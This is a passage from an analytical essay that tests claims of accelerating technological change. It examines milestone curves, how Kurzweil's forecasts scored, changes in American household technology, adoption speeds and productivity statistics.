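This formula is almost the same as the one that follows from Modis's exponential fit, apart from the end date. It implies that the gap after each milestone is about half the time left until the end date. Milestones therefore come about once per thousand years when the end date is two thousand years away, and about once per century when it is two hundred years away.

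Korotayev had doubted both lists and took them seriously only when he saw how closely the two curves agreed. Each fit had an R² of about 0.999, meaning that the curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in the data, but most of that fit comes from the enormous range of dates. The gap after a past milestone can't be longer than the milestone's age, because the next one has already happened. If each gap were a random fraction of the milestone's age, between a fifth and nine tenths, and the ages ran from 50 years to 10 billion, a straight line on logarithmic scales would still have an R² of about 0.99.

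The end date also depends almost entirely on the gaps between the last few milestones, because moving it by thirty years makes no visible difference to the fit for milestones a million years old. It varies with the method too. Panov got 2004 from his own list, and Korotayev got 2027 from the same list using a different method.

#### A singular date as the start of a slowdown

Korotayev interprets 2027 or 2029 as an inflection point after which the pace of change falls over the long term, not as the start of a technological takeoff. He thinks the slowdown probably began a few decades before then. His main reason is an analogy with world population, which followed a hyperbola with almost the same end date until the early 1970s and then diverged from it. LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, likewise expects the long hyperbolic trend to break, with change continuing at a slower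 pace.

A slowdown beginning in the 1970s is plausible, since no real quantity becomes infinite, but the milestones provide little support for it. If the pace had started to fall then, the last gaps between milestones should be longer than the curve predicts. Modis's last gap is a little longer (45 years against a predicted 38), while Panov's, from 1950 to 1991, is almost exactly the predicted length. The slowdown is inferred from the analogy, and dating it requires other kinds of evidence.

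Taken literally, the hyperbola fitted to Modis's list puts the milestones after 1995 at about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026. It implies a rate of one milestone a year by December 2026.

### The overdue milestones and the arrival of AI

In 2012, Modis looked for the next milestone, which the exponential fit had put in 2009, and found no obvious candidate. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in a journal in 2022), he wrote that five new milestones should have arrived according to the forecast, but none had. He saw many smaller advances but nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He kept the dates from the logistic fit and suggested that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology, bioengineering and crewed flight to Mars might together count as the 2033 milestone.

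Modis soon changed his mind about the timing. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. He also rebuilt the dataset to cover only the human period since the domestication of fire. It has 128 events in 14 clusters, the last of which includes big data, social media and AI. A new logistic fit puts the next milestone in 2050 or 2052, depending on whether he uses all the events or only the 56 that appear at least twice. In his 2026 paper, he keeps a date of around 2050 and suggests that the next cluster could combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

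If AI belongs on the list, it came fourteen years later than the exponential fit predicted and ten years earlier than the logistic fit predicted. The exponential fit also predicted four more milestones by 2021, so it did worse than the fourteen-year error alone would indicate. The logistic fit got the number of milestones roughly right, but one event that missed its predicted date by a decade is weak evidence for a curve that runs to 2515.

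The last four gaps on the new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. They are still getting shorter, though more slowly than before. Among these four, each gap is on average about 1.5 times shorter than the one before it, compared with about 2.2 times over the whole list.

Believers in a singularity and believers in a slowdown can both cite AI as support, so adding it to the list of milestones does not settle which curve is right. If the gaps between milestones keep shrinking by the long-run factor of 2.2, starting from the latest gap of 28 years, the next milestone comes in about 2036 and the series ends in about 2046, a year after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Modis's logistic fit to the same milestones puts the next one around 2050, with longer and longer gaps after that.

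The logistic peak has moved too. The 2012 chapter put the peak of change in the universe in the mid-1990s, and the new list puts it between the internet and AI. Each peak is close to the last milestone on its list. This looks like a sign that the fit tends to place the peak wherever the list ends, although Modis takes it as further support for his view that people now live at the peak of change. His forecast for the next milestone also mostly repeats the latest gap. AI arrived 28 years after the internet, and he expects the next milestone 27 to 29 years after AI.

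### Whether the acceleration is in history or in memory

Modis added an afterthought to his 2012 chapter that could undermine all of these forecasts. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. People notice recent events more, and fewer of the older ones stay in collective memory. He thought this alone could explain the whole pattern. (He recalled in 2025 that the book's editor had objected vehemently to the passage.)

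The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the same doubt about his own forecast. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he noted that breakthroughs in computing had come at intervals of roughly two centuries, one century and half a century: the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage's programmable design in the 1830s, the theory and first working computers of the 1930s, and the World Wide Web in 1990. He expected the next radical change by 2015 and convergence between 2030 and 2040. He then asked whether the pattern came from how people remember the past. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he suggested that people and history books give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that get exponentially longer the further back they lie. That could also explain why there have always been prophets who think the end is near.

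His rule produces exactly the curve that Korotayev found. Suppose events of equal weight happen at a constant rate, but a compiler keeps only one from 50 to 100 years ago, one from 100 to 200 years ago, one from 200 to 400 and so on. The gap after each event will then be about half the event's age. On Modis's original list, the gaps from the wheel to modern physics are between 41% and 63% of the milestone's age, and the last one is 90%. The number of remembered events per year is proportional to

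1 / (date of compilation − t),

which is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the moment someone writes the list.

The possibility of a habit of memory that everyone shares also weakens the argument from independent lists. Modis and Panov used different sources, so one person's quirks probably don't explain their agreement. But both looked back from about the year 2000, so a shared habit would give them the same curve.

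#### Do the end dates move with the observer?

Lists of milestones compiled in different periods should point to the same end date if the acceleration is real, but later lists should point to later dates if the acceleration reflects what people remember. Kelly predicted the second result, arguing on his blog, The Technium, that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then.

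Modis's list does not support Kelly's point. Extrapolating its six gaps from early agriculture to the Industrial Revolution puts the end of the series at around 2120 to 2160, more than three centuries after 1800. But someone in 1800 would have made their own list, probably with more entries from the eighteenth century, and the end date would have moved closer to 1800. Kelly's point therefore holds only if memory works as Schmidhuber suggests, and does not follow from the mathematics of the chart alone.

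Korotayev mentions some older attempts that help. The historian Henry Adams tried the exercise in 1909, and Sergey Grinchenko did so in 2001.

| Who calculated | When | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 or 2025, in two versions |
| Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 |
| Modis's exponential fit | 2002 | 2021–2022 |
| Panov | 2003–2005 | 2004 |
| Schmidhuber | mid-2000s | 2030–2040 |
| Korotayev, from Panov's list | 2018 | 2027 |
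| Korotayev, from Modis's list | 2018 | 2029 |

Apart from Adams's second version, every forecast date falls within about 35 years of when it was calculated. A memory effect would produce this pattern, but there are only six forecasters, and most of them worked within two decades of each other. Adams's date of 2025 fits Kelly's argument poorly, because it was more than a century away when Adams calculated it and is close to the modern estimates.

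#### Modis's reply

In 2025 Modis answered his own afterthought by arguing that the most important events are remembered. He said his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten an event that important. He also thought that important milestones are recognised at once, as the internet and AI were.

This accounts for forgetting but not for the level of detail. Modis's Renaissance milestone combines the printing press, the scientific method, gunpowder and the European discovery of America, while the 120 years from electricity to AI have four separate milestones. A historian in the year 3000 might easily merge those four into one scientific and computing revolution, and most of the recent acceleration would disappear even if no invention had been forgotten. Something similar has already happened to social media. In 2012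 Modis doubted that Facebook deserved a place among the milestones, and by 2025 social media was part of the AI cluster.

### How compilers shape the result

Choosing the events partly means deciding what matters, and the milestones chosen are not the same as major technological advances. The lists include the Buddha, the fall of Rome, the Cold War and the end of the Communist bloc, none of which is a technology. Boyer added two future milestones, in which humans first devastate the environment and then disappear. The contraceptive pill, which Nordmann counted among the few big changes of his lifetime, is not among the headline events on Modis's lists.

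The 2025 dataset is probably less independent than it looks. Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but only two of them are among the four scientists he names as contributors. All four saw his list before suggesting one or two additions each. He took another 25 milestones from ChatGPT and edited them himself. A language model trained on existing histories will tend to return the events that other compilers have already chosen, so ChatGPT's suggestions can't do much to correct a bias those compilers share.

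Merging events into clusters also biases the analysis. Modis's histograms use time intervals that get longer towards the past, so two events 300 years apart count separately if they are recent but fall into the same interval if they happened 50,000 years ago. Some such scheme is unavoidable when the dates span billions of years, but it pushes the clusters towards the spacing that the analysis then detects.

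Averaging also moves the dates. Modis's list puts the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs at 55 million years ago, because its date is averaged with those of later events in its cluster. Panov puts the extinction at 66 million. On Modis's original list, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and people domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. On his new list, fire comes first, at 700,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* follows at 300,000. Modis also dates the invention of agriculture to 19,200 years ago, which Korotayev identifies as a misprint for 11,000. These discrepancies have little effect on a curve that spans billions of years, but they suggest that nobody should rely on these methods to get a date right to within a decade.

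### Milestones that nobody has recognised yet

Kelly holds that people recognise a transition only afterwards. Someone who agrees might still defend the exponential forecast by saying that the missing milestones have already happened but have not yet been recognised. Modis's dating rule allows for some delay, since he dates a milestone from when society begins to feel its effects, not from the discovery.

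Delay can explain one missing milestone much more easily than several. The exponential fit predicted five before the end of 2021. If AI is one of them, arriving late, four are still missing. If each of the four independently had an even chance of going unrecognised, the chance that all four did would be one in sixteen. The real chance could be higher, because the same cause may have hidden more than one. But anyone who argues that the four went unrecognised also has to explain why people recognised AI almost immediately and overlooked four equally important events in the years just before it.

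The milestones predicted by the exponential forecast did not come, so the forecast was wrong if the lists record history fairly. If memory distorts the lists, the forecast never had a sound basis. The logistic forecast has not failed in the same way, but it uses the same dates, so the same doubts apply to it. The next milestone that could test it is not due until about 2050.

The broad claim that change has accelerated is safer than a forecast of yearly advances. Even a historian who merged every milestone since 1900 into one would find more change in the last thousand years than in the thousand years after people first made rock art. But a forecast of yearly advances needs a reliable rate of change for recent decades, which the lists can't provide.

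Nobody who worked out the curves in detail expected the yearly advances. Modis calculated the exponential dates to argue against them, Korotayev reads his hyperbola as the start of a slowdown, and Kurzweil rejects any extension of his chart. The absence of these advances therefore refutes an extrapolation more than it refutes these three people's views. But Kurzweil separately claims that the pace of progress doubles every decade, and if he can't extend the milestones into the present, he needs other evidence for that claim.

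## Everyday technology since the internet, predicted and actual

Kurzweil's descriptions of daily life are a better test of steady acceleration than lists of milestones, because they are dated predictions that anyone can check against what happened. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described 2009 and 2019 in detail, from the displays people would wear to how long they would live. If progress was doubling every decade as he claimed, homes in 2019 should have looked roughly as he described.

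### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Of the ratings from his nine volunteers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the shares were 30% and 57%.

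Kurzweil gave himself a much higher mark. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he rated 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up his often-repeated 86%. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he thought the technology was only a few years away, and he considered this fair because the book made its predictions by decade.

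Much of the gap comes from how Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions. He counted his prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. He also counted the prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, because he classed cameras and music players as portable computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objects to this kind of definition. In 2005 Kurzweil said computers would disappear as distinct objects by 2010, but if pocket devices count as a disappearance, it had already happened when he said it, so the prediction can't show that anything has changed.

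Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the resulting percentages, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), Armstrong told the volunteers to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019, ignoring the pandemic, and to disregard how trivial a prediction was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as true. The two predictions that scored best, neither of which describes a major advance, were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption.

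The programmer Dan Luu (2022) pointed out that 12% is the share of ratings that were "true", not the share of predictions. When he averaged the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true" and 32 rounded to "false". He also thought the totals meant little because volunteers could skip statements, but this probably didn't matter much, since 24 of the 34 rated everything and supplied at least 82% of the ratings. With averaging, a few dissenters can keep a statement from rounding to either "true" or "false", and the clearly false share falls from 52% to 30%. By either method, false predictions far outnumber true ones.

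Luu scored a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an article had cited to support the 86% figure, and found that 7% were accurate.

Some of Armstrong's readers suspected that the volunteers didn't know about the latest products. That could explain some low marks, but hardly those for the worst predictions. For example, the volunteers didn't need to follow technology news to know that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch was not widely available in 2019.

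### What he got wrong and what came true late

Many of the failed predictions concern virtual reality. Kurzweil expected people to communicate mainly through three-dimensional displays in their glasses and contact lenses, and to touch one another at a distance. Several of the 105 statements depend on this idea, so one mistake is counted several times, and the percentage of false predictions makes his general judgment look worse than it was.

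He also expected lifespan to exceed 100 by 2019, when American life expectancy was about 79. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. At the American rate, going from 77 to 100 would take 115 years.

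Kurzweil's forecasts missed even in computer hardware, supposedly his strongest subject. He predicted that $4,000 (in 1999 dollars) would buy 20 million billion calculations per second by 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on the blog Future and Cosmos, puts the actual figure about a thousand times lower. Luu traces the error to a curve that Kurzweil fitted to the history of computing. The curve bent upwards partly because he included one very old data point from before silicon chips. Engineers at the time already expected a slowdown, because smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

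He did better with software. About seven years after Armstrong's 2013 post, a commenter on it noted that the predictions of speech transcription, translation apps and widely used neural networks had all come true, though mostly in the previous few years. The commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extending the trends in speech and translation software at the time.

A few more of his predictions have come true since 2019. For comparison, Future and Cosmos stated that year that nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it, and that people were not forming relationships with software.

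| Kurzweil's prediction for 2019 | In 2019 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People are beginning to use automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers | False, or true of very few people | True |
| Simulated teachers conduct most learning | False | Chatbots can teach, but people still do most teaching |
| Most roads have automated driving systems | False | False, though driverless taxis operate in several US cities |
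| People communicate mainly through displays in glasses and contact lenses | False | False |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | False | False |

Driverless taxis show how far a working technology can be from ordinary use. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) counted only two American operators running taxis without safety drivers. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

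If Kurzweil was only ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, though his prediction about life expectancy almost certainly won't be. If everything takes twice as long as he expected, the deadline is 2039. In that case he was wrong about the pace of change and not just the dates, because the change he expected in 20 years will have taken 40.

In his 2010 essay, Kurzweil gave a narrower version of his theory that fits this pattern better. He wrote that the law of accelerating returns applies only to information technologies, and gave razors as an example of what it does not cover. This limit is hard to reconcile with his claim about the overall rate of progress. It would explain why software changed faster than kitchens, but it doesn't excuse the forecasts about health, because he argued in the same essay that medicine had just become an information technology.

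### Comparing generations

Several writers have made comparisons like Nordmann's between his own life and his grandmother's. In Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* (2019), the journalist Wade Roush used the life of Charles Lindbergh. Lindbergh had dinner in 1927 with Orville Wright, who had made the first powered flight, and in 1969 he was Neil Armstrong's guest at the launch of Apollo 11, which made the first Moon landing. Roush followed the economist Robert Gordon in arguing that the key technologies of modern life were in place by 1970, with computing as the only notable exception since. He complained that self-driving cars, gene therapy and nuclear fusion were stuck at the prototype stage. Self-driving cars have since moved past that stage in some cities, but fusion power stations have not.

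In Do the Math's *You Call this Progress?* (2015), the physicist Tom Murphy imagined one person who sleeps from 1885 to 1950 and another who sleeps from 1950 to 2015. The first wakes to cars, aeroplanes, radio, television and nuclear weapons. The second wakes to mobile phones, computers and satellite navigation, but can understand a mobile phone as a telephone without a cord and a computer as an interactive television. Murphy thought it obvious that the first sleeper would be more bewildered.

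This is persuasive for household objects. But Murphy then made a stronger claim, which he called slightly overstated, that no major invention had appeared since his birth in 1970. He excluded computers and mobile phones because early versions already existed, and he classed the internet as a refinement too, however much it had changed people's lives. The same rule, applied as strictly to the things that bewilder his first sleeper, would remove toasters and electric ranges, which do the work of older stoves with a new source of heat. Aeroplanes, radio and nuclear fission would stay, so the earlier period still has more major inventions, though fewer than Murphy credits it with.

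He was more cautious about medicine, where he admitted he lacked expertise. His list of vaccines since 1970 includes chickenpox, hepatitis A and B, meningitis and rotavirus. He thought researchers had tackled the easier diseases first, and that progress per dollar of research had surely fallen.

### A household in 1900, 1950, 2000 and 2026

One of Murphy's readers suggested that the main change between generations was in who could afford things. Refrigerators, cars and well-heated homes existed in the 1930s, but mostly for the rich. Comparing typical American households therefore gives a fairer picture than listing invention dates.

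| | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Most households carry it in | About two-thirds have hot and cold piped water, a bath or shower, and a flush toilet | More than 99% have all of these | Same as 2000 |
| Light | Mostly kerosene and gas | Electric in nearly all homes | Electric | Electric, increasingly LED |
| Appliances | Almost none electric | Radio, refrigerator, often a washing machine | Also a dryer, microwave and often a dishwasher | Much the same, sometimes with a robot vacuum cleaner |
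| Fastest ordinary travel | Express train, about 60 mph | Propeller airliner, about 300 mph | Jet airliner, about 550 mph | Jet airliner, about 550 mph |
| Medicine | A few vaccines, no antibiotics | Antibiotics, vaccines for diphtheria and tetanus | Polio and measles vaccines, medical scanners | mRNA vaccines, effective weight-loss drugs |
| Communication | Letters and telegrams | A telephone in most homes | Telephone, television and often email | Smartphones, video calls and AI chatbots |

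Homes changed enormously in physical terms before 2000 and have barely changed since. *The 100-Year March of Technology in 1 Graph*, reposted by the news site MacSurfer, reports that fewer than a tenth of families had electricity or a telephone in 1900. The World Economic Forum's *Why household appliances are the 20th century's most disruptive technologies* (2015) cites research by Jeremy Greenwood and colleagues on household labour. In 1890, only a quarter of houses had running water and none had central heating, so the average household hauled 7 tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water a year. The time spent preparing meals, washing clothes and cleaning fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1970.

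Some of this happened later than is usually assumed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Census of Housing Tables* shows that nearly half of American homes lacked what the Bureau defines as complete plumbing in 1940, a third in 1950, a sixth in 1960 and 1% in 1990. Plumbing & Mechanical's *Number Of Homes Without Plumbing Dropped In 2000* gives 0.64% for 2000. For people who gained a bathroom in the 1950s and 1960s, the change was as large as any Nordmann lists for his grandmother, even though the technology was not new.

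Technology could advance as fast as ever and still be unable to repeat the improvements of the early twentieth century, because those improvements left less to improve. The fall in housework saved 40 hours a week and left 18, so a perfect household robot could save less than half as much. Child mortality fell by 80% during the life of Nordmann's grandmother, so ending every remaining child death would lower the rate by only a quarter as much.

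Physical limits can't explain the stall in travel speeds, which are nowhere near any such limit. Ordinary top speeds rose about fivefold between 1900 and 1950, nearly doubled again by 2000 and have not risen since. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound, but its operators retired it in 2003. Growth in life expectancy has slowed too. Life expectancy was about 49 in 1900, 68 in 1950, 77 in 2000 and 79 in the mid-2020s. Much of the early gain came from a fall in infant deaths that could not be repeated, but if life expectancy had begun to accelerate towards Kurzweil's 100, the change would be visible by now.

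These figures cover only the United States. Another of Murphy's readers objected that most of the world could not take such things for granted. A family in rural India that got electricity and a mobile phone after 2000 has lived through much faster change than Nordmann did. This matters for measuring human welfare, but it is weaker evidence that technology is accelerating, because most of the technology such families gained was decades old.

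### The smartphone as a test case

The smartphone, in the communication row, is the best candidate for a major advance since the internet. Roush called the iPhone this century's one signature technological achievement, while Murphy counts mobile phones as a refinement of older devices. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, an article from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls the smartphone a transformative innovation, but also one more step in computing platforms that had been improving steadily for 40 or 50 years.

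The smartphone has changed how most people live, so it counts as a major advance whatever its parts are. It did things that neither a desktop computer nor an ordinary mobile phone could do. A driver can follow live directions through an unfamiliar city, and a stranger with a car can find a passenger on a street corner. Both depend on having the internet, a location sensor and a screen in one portable device.

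If the smartphone counts only as a portable form of the internet, older inventions have to be merged in the same way. Television becomes radio with pictures, and the refrigerator, the washing machine and the electric lamp all become electricity. A rough count on that rule still gives electricity, the petrol engine, broadcasting, antibiotics and plastics for the first half of the twentieth century, against computing and perhaps one or two others since 1970. Counting every device separately makes both lists far longer, but the older period still does well.

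Neither rule produces one major advance a year. In a 2010 essay, Kurzweil asked readers to imagine life without social networks, wikis, blogs, tweets, mobile phones and search engines, most of which had spread over the previous fifteen years or so. Even if all six count as major advances, and blogs may not, that is one every two and a half years. A list for 1995 to 2026 with the web, mobile phones, search, social media, smartphones, satellite navigation, streaming and AI chatbots would have eight entries in 31 years.

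ITIF also explains how computing power can grow exponentially while life changes at an ordinary speed. A computer that is twice as fast isn't twice as useful, since it mostly does the same things a little more quickly. Suppose each doubling of power P adds the same amount of benefit B. Then B = log₂ P, and if power doubles every two years,

P = 2^(t/2), so B = t/2.

If each doubling of computing power added the same benefit, benefits would grow in a straight line even if hardware followed Kurzweil's curve perfectly. This assumption is too simple, because some uses, such as video calls, appear suddenly once hardware is good enough. But it shows why a chart of computing power is a poor guide to the number of major advances.

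### Whether people adopt technology faster

People often reply that new technologies now spread much faster. P2P Foundation's *Technology Adoption Statistics Show Acceleration over Time* supports this with American figures. The flush toilet took 129 years to reach every household, and the car took 78 years to peak at 92%. The mobile phone took 25 years and the internet 23.

The figures for mobile phones and the internet start when 10% of households already had them and stop short of 100%. The figure for the toilet includes its slow early spread and the last few households to get one. Different endpoints can give very different adoption times for the same technology. P2P Foundation gives 47 years for the refrigerator, but BGR's *The Most Disruptive Technology Of The Last Century Isn't The Smartphone* cites its spread over about ten years as an example of unusually rapid adoption.

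A logistic curve gives a rough way to compare unlike figures. If p is the share of households that own something and every household will eventually own it, ln(p/(1 − p)) rises in a straight line over time. Two known shares give the line's slope, α, and ownership then takes about 4.39/α years to go from 10% to 90%. The radio figures below come from ITIF and the others from P2P Foundation.

| Technology | Change in ownership | Years taken | Implied years from 10% to 90% |
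|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 10% to 68% | 10 | 15 |
| Mobile phone | 10% to 96% | 25 | 20 |
| Internet | 10% to 88% | 23 | 24 |
| Computer | 20% to 89% | 24 | 30 |

On this scale, radio spread faster than any of the three newer technologies, and television was probably even faster. ITIF reports that television reached half of American homes within eight years of going on sale. If 1% of homes had a set at the start, going from 10% to 90% would have taken about eight years. Each of these estimates relies on only two data points, and P2P Foundation doesn't make its sources clear, so small differences aren't meaningful. But the estimates are enough to undermine the claim that adoption in general has accelerated.

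Smartphone adoption looks fast or ordinary depending on the starting date. About half of American adults had a smartphone by 2012 or 2013, about five or six years after the iPhone came out. But the BlackBerry smartphone and the Treo came out in 2002, and counting from then, reaching half of adults took about ten years, slightly longer than television took.

Lists of adoption times are also biased toward fast adoption among recent technologies. A technology that went on sale in 2000 and needs 50 years to reach most homes can't yet appear on a list of technologies that reached most homes, so the list would show shrinking times even if adoption had not sped up. ITIF supplies some of the missing cases, including home robots, on sale since 2002, Fitbits, since 2007, and consumer 3D printers, since 2010. None was in anywhere near half of homes when the article appeared. ITIF's claim that biometrics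 had failed to reach widespread use two decades after a forecast in 2000 is less convincing, because millions of people were unlocking their phones with a fingerprint by then.

The old technologies also faced harder conditions. ITIF points out that most Americans were poor when the telephone went on sale, so it would have spread slowly no matter how good it was. Piped water needed trenches and sewers, while a phone app runs on a phone its user already owns. Higher incomes and existing networks could explain faster adoption today even if the rate of invention has not changed.

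### Whether people have stopped noticing change

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argues instead in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that the takeoff has already started and feels undramatic because people adapt quickly. They are amazed that a machine can write a good paragraph and soon wonder when it will write a good novel. He thinks exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so living through a singularity will seem impressive but manageable. He concedes that robots are not yet walking the streets and that most people don't talk to AI all day. Altman has a commercial interest in this view.

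People have always got used to new technology. Nordmann's grandmother presumably stopped marvelling at electric light within a few months. Habituation can therefore make recent progress look smaller than earlier progress only if it has grown stronger, or if recent advances arrive in steps too small to remember. The second is plausible for software, which changes every few weeks without the user getting a new machine.

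People overestimate technological change just as often as they underestimate it. ITIF quotes Alvin Toffler's 1970 claim that the changes under way were probably bigger than the industrial revolution, and recalls that Henry Adams felt his "historical neck broken" by a dynamo in 1900. ITIF suggests that people overestimate change in a few striking things and ignore what stays the same. Impressions of fast progress are therefore no more reliable than impressions of slow progress.

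In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that people have adapted to AI at all. He thinks they are used to it mainly in the sense that they ignore it, apart from taking a few easy benefits. This differs from Altman's explanation because people who ignore a technology, unlike those who adapt to it, go on living as before.

Records made at the time can help to separate these explanations, because they don't depend on what people later notice or remember. Time diaries would show hours moving from one activity to another even if people had forgotten the change. The change in housework, at 40 hours a week, is an example of a large effect. Records of plumbing, travel speeds and life expectancy show that improvement in the physical conditions of American life really did slow, which habituation can't explain. The spread of the internet from a tenth of homes to nearly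 nine-tenths is just as real, and here people might be overlooking how much has happened.

Kurzweil's scored predictions also help test whether people have overlooked major advances because they got used to them. Armstrong's volunteers judged whether specific statements about 2019 were true, which didn't require them to remember being amazed. If the predicted changes had arrived and become routine, the volunteers should have judged many more of the statements true. Habituation therefore doesn't explain why Kurzweil's version of 2019 failed to appear, though the exercise could miss advances he never predicted.

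Taking a technology away from people for a month would test how much they rely on it, and economists use a related method to value free online services. But the test would measure dependence better than novelty, since a person can come to depend on a smartphone just because their bank has closed its branches.

People leaving prison after twenty years resemble Murphy's sleepers because they have missed two decades of gradual adaptation. Researchers could compare how much help with everyday technology such people needed when released in the 1950s and in the 2020s. If the recent group struggles more, everyone else has probably stopped noticing many of the changes, but if it struggles less, Murphy is probably right about the pace of change in daily life.

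## The slowdown in productivity and in the yield of research

Productivity statistics don't depend on which inventions people find impressive, so they are a useful check on comparisons between generations. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises when workers get more equipment or education, or when technology improves. Total factor productivity leaves out the effects of equipment and education.

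### American productivity from 1920 to 2022

Growth in both measures fell sharply after 1970, recovered for about a decade as the internet spread, and then fell again.

| Period | Output per hour (% a year) | Total factor productivity (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1970–1994 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1994–2004 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2004–2022 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The figures up to 2004 come from Robert Gordon, the economist whose view Roush followed. *Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon, 2016) gives output per hour for 1920–70 and 1994–2004, and *Prof. Gordon's Views About Productivity and US Futures* (Strassmann, 2016) reproduces his figure for 1970–94. His estimates of total factor productivity appear in MIT Technology Review's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016). The last row averages the growth rates for 2005 to early 2022 in *A New Interpretation of Productivity Growth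 Dynamics* (Gordon and Sayed, 2022). Annual figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private nonfarm business total factor productivity increased 0.7 percent in 2023* (2024) give almost the same average for total factor productivity.

At these rates, total factor productivity rose about 2.5-fold in the 50 years to 1970 and by only about 40% in the next 52 years. If the pace of technology had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil claims, growth should have been faster in each row of the table than in the row above, but this happened only once. Kurzweil could answer that the statistics miss most of the improvement, but the share they miss would have to grow every decade.

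The rows come from slightly different series, and the size of the recovery around 2000 depends on the series. For the business sector, Gordon and Sayed give total factor productivity growth of 1.8% a year between 1996 and 2004, not far below the 2.2% of 1950–72. The slump afterwards appears in every series. Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021) quotes an estimate that slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for 65% of the fall in labour productivity growth from the boom years. Weaker investment and slower gains in workers' skills explain the remaining third or so.

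Recessions distort productivity figures for short periods. Gordon and Sayed argue that firms panicked in 2008–09 and cut working hours by more than the fall in output required, which raised output per hour. Rehiring then held it down until about 2016. The pattern repeated faster in the pandemic, when output per hour grew 4.1% in 2020 and then at an annual rate of only 0.6% over the next five quarters. But an average over 17 years includes both the layoffs and the rehiring, so these swings can't explain much of the long slowdown.

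Fernald and Li (2022), in *The Impact of COVID on Productivity and Potential Output*, describe American productivity growth as switching between fast and slow regimes. They cite an estimate that each regime lasts about 15 years on average, and they treat the chance of a switch as independent of how long the current regime has lasted. On those assumptions, about 30% of slow regimes would last 18 years or more. The slump after 2004 was therefore not unusually long. It is weak evidence about how fast productivity will grow in the 2030s, but much stronger evidence against a smooth acceleration already under way.

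### The case that the great inventions could happen only once

The economist Tyler Cowen popularized the subject of the slowdown in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that the United States had grown quickly by picking low-hanging fruit: free land, a burst of fundamental inventions, and many bright people who had previously had little schooling. By the early 1970s most of this fruit was gone, and the typical family's income began to grow much more slowly. Cowen didn't expect the stagnation to last forever. In 2016 he told MIT Technology Review that big advances in AI, biotechnology and the treatment of mental illness were possible, perhaps in 15 to 20 years.

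Gordon is more pessimistic. He calls 1870 to 1970 a special century, unrepeatable "because so many of its achievements could happen only once". Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72, and infant mortality fell from 22% in 1890 to less than 1% after 1950. He attributes most of this to inventions that clustered in the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine. He thinks progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communication and information, with much less in food, clothing, housing and transport.

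He also thinks the digital revolution had delivered most of its gains by 2005. Offices had replaced paper with networked computers and flat screens, and shops and banks still relied on bar codes and cash machines from the 1980s. He forecast that output per hour would grow 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040, even with further innovation in robotics, AI and driverless vehicles.

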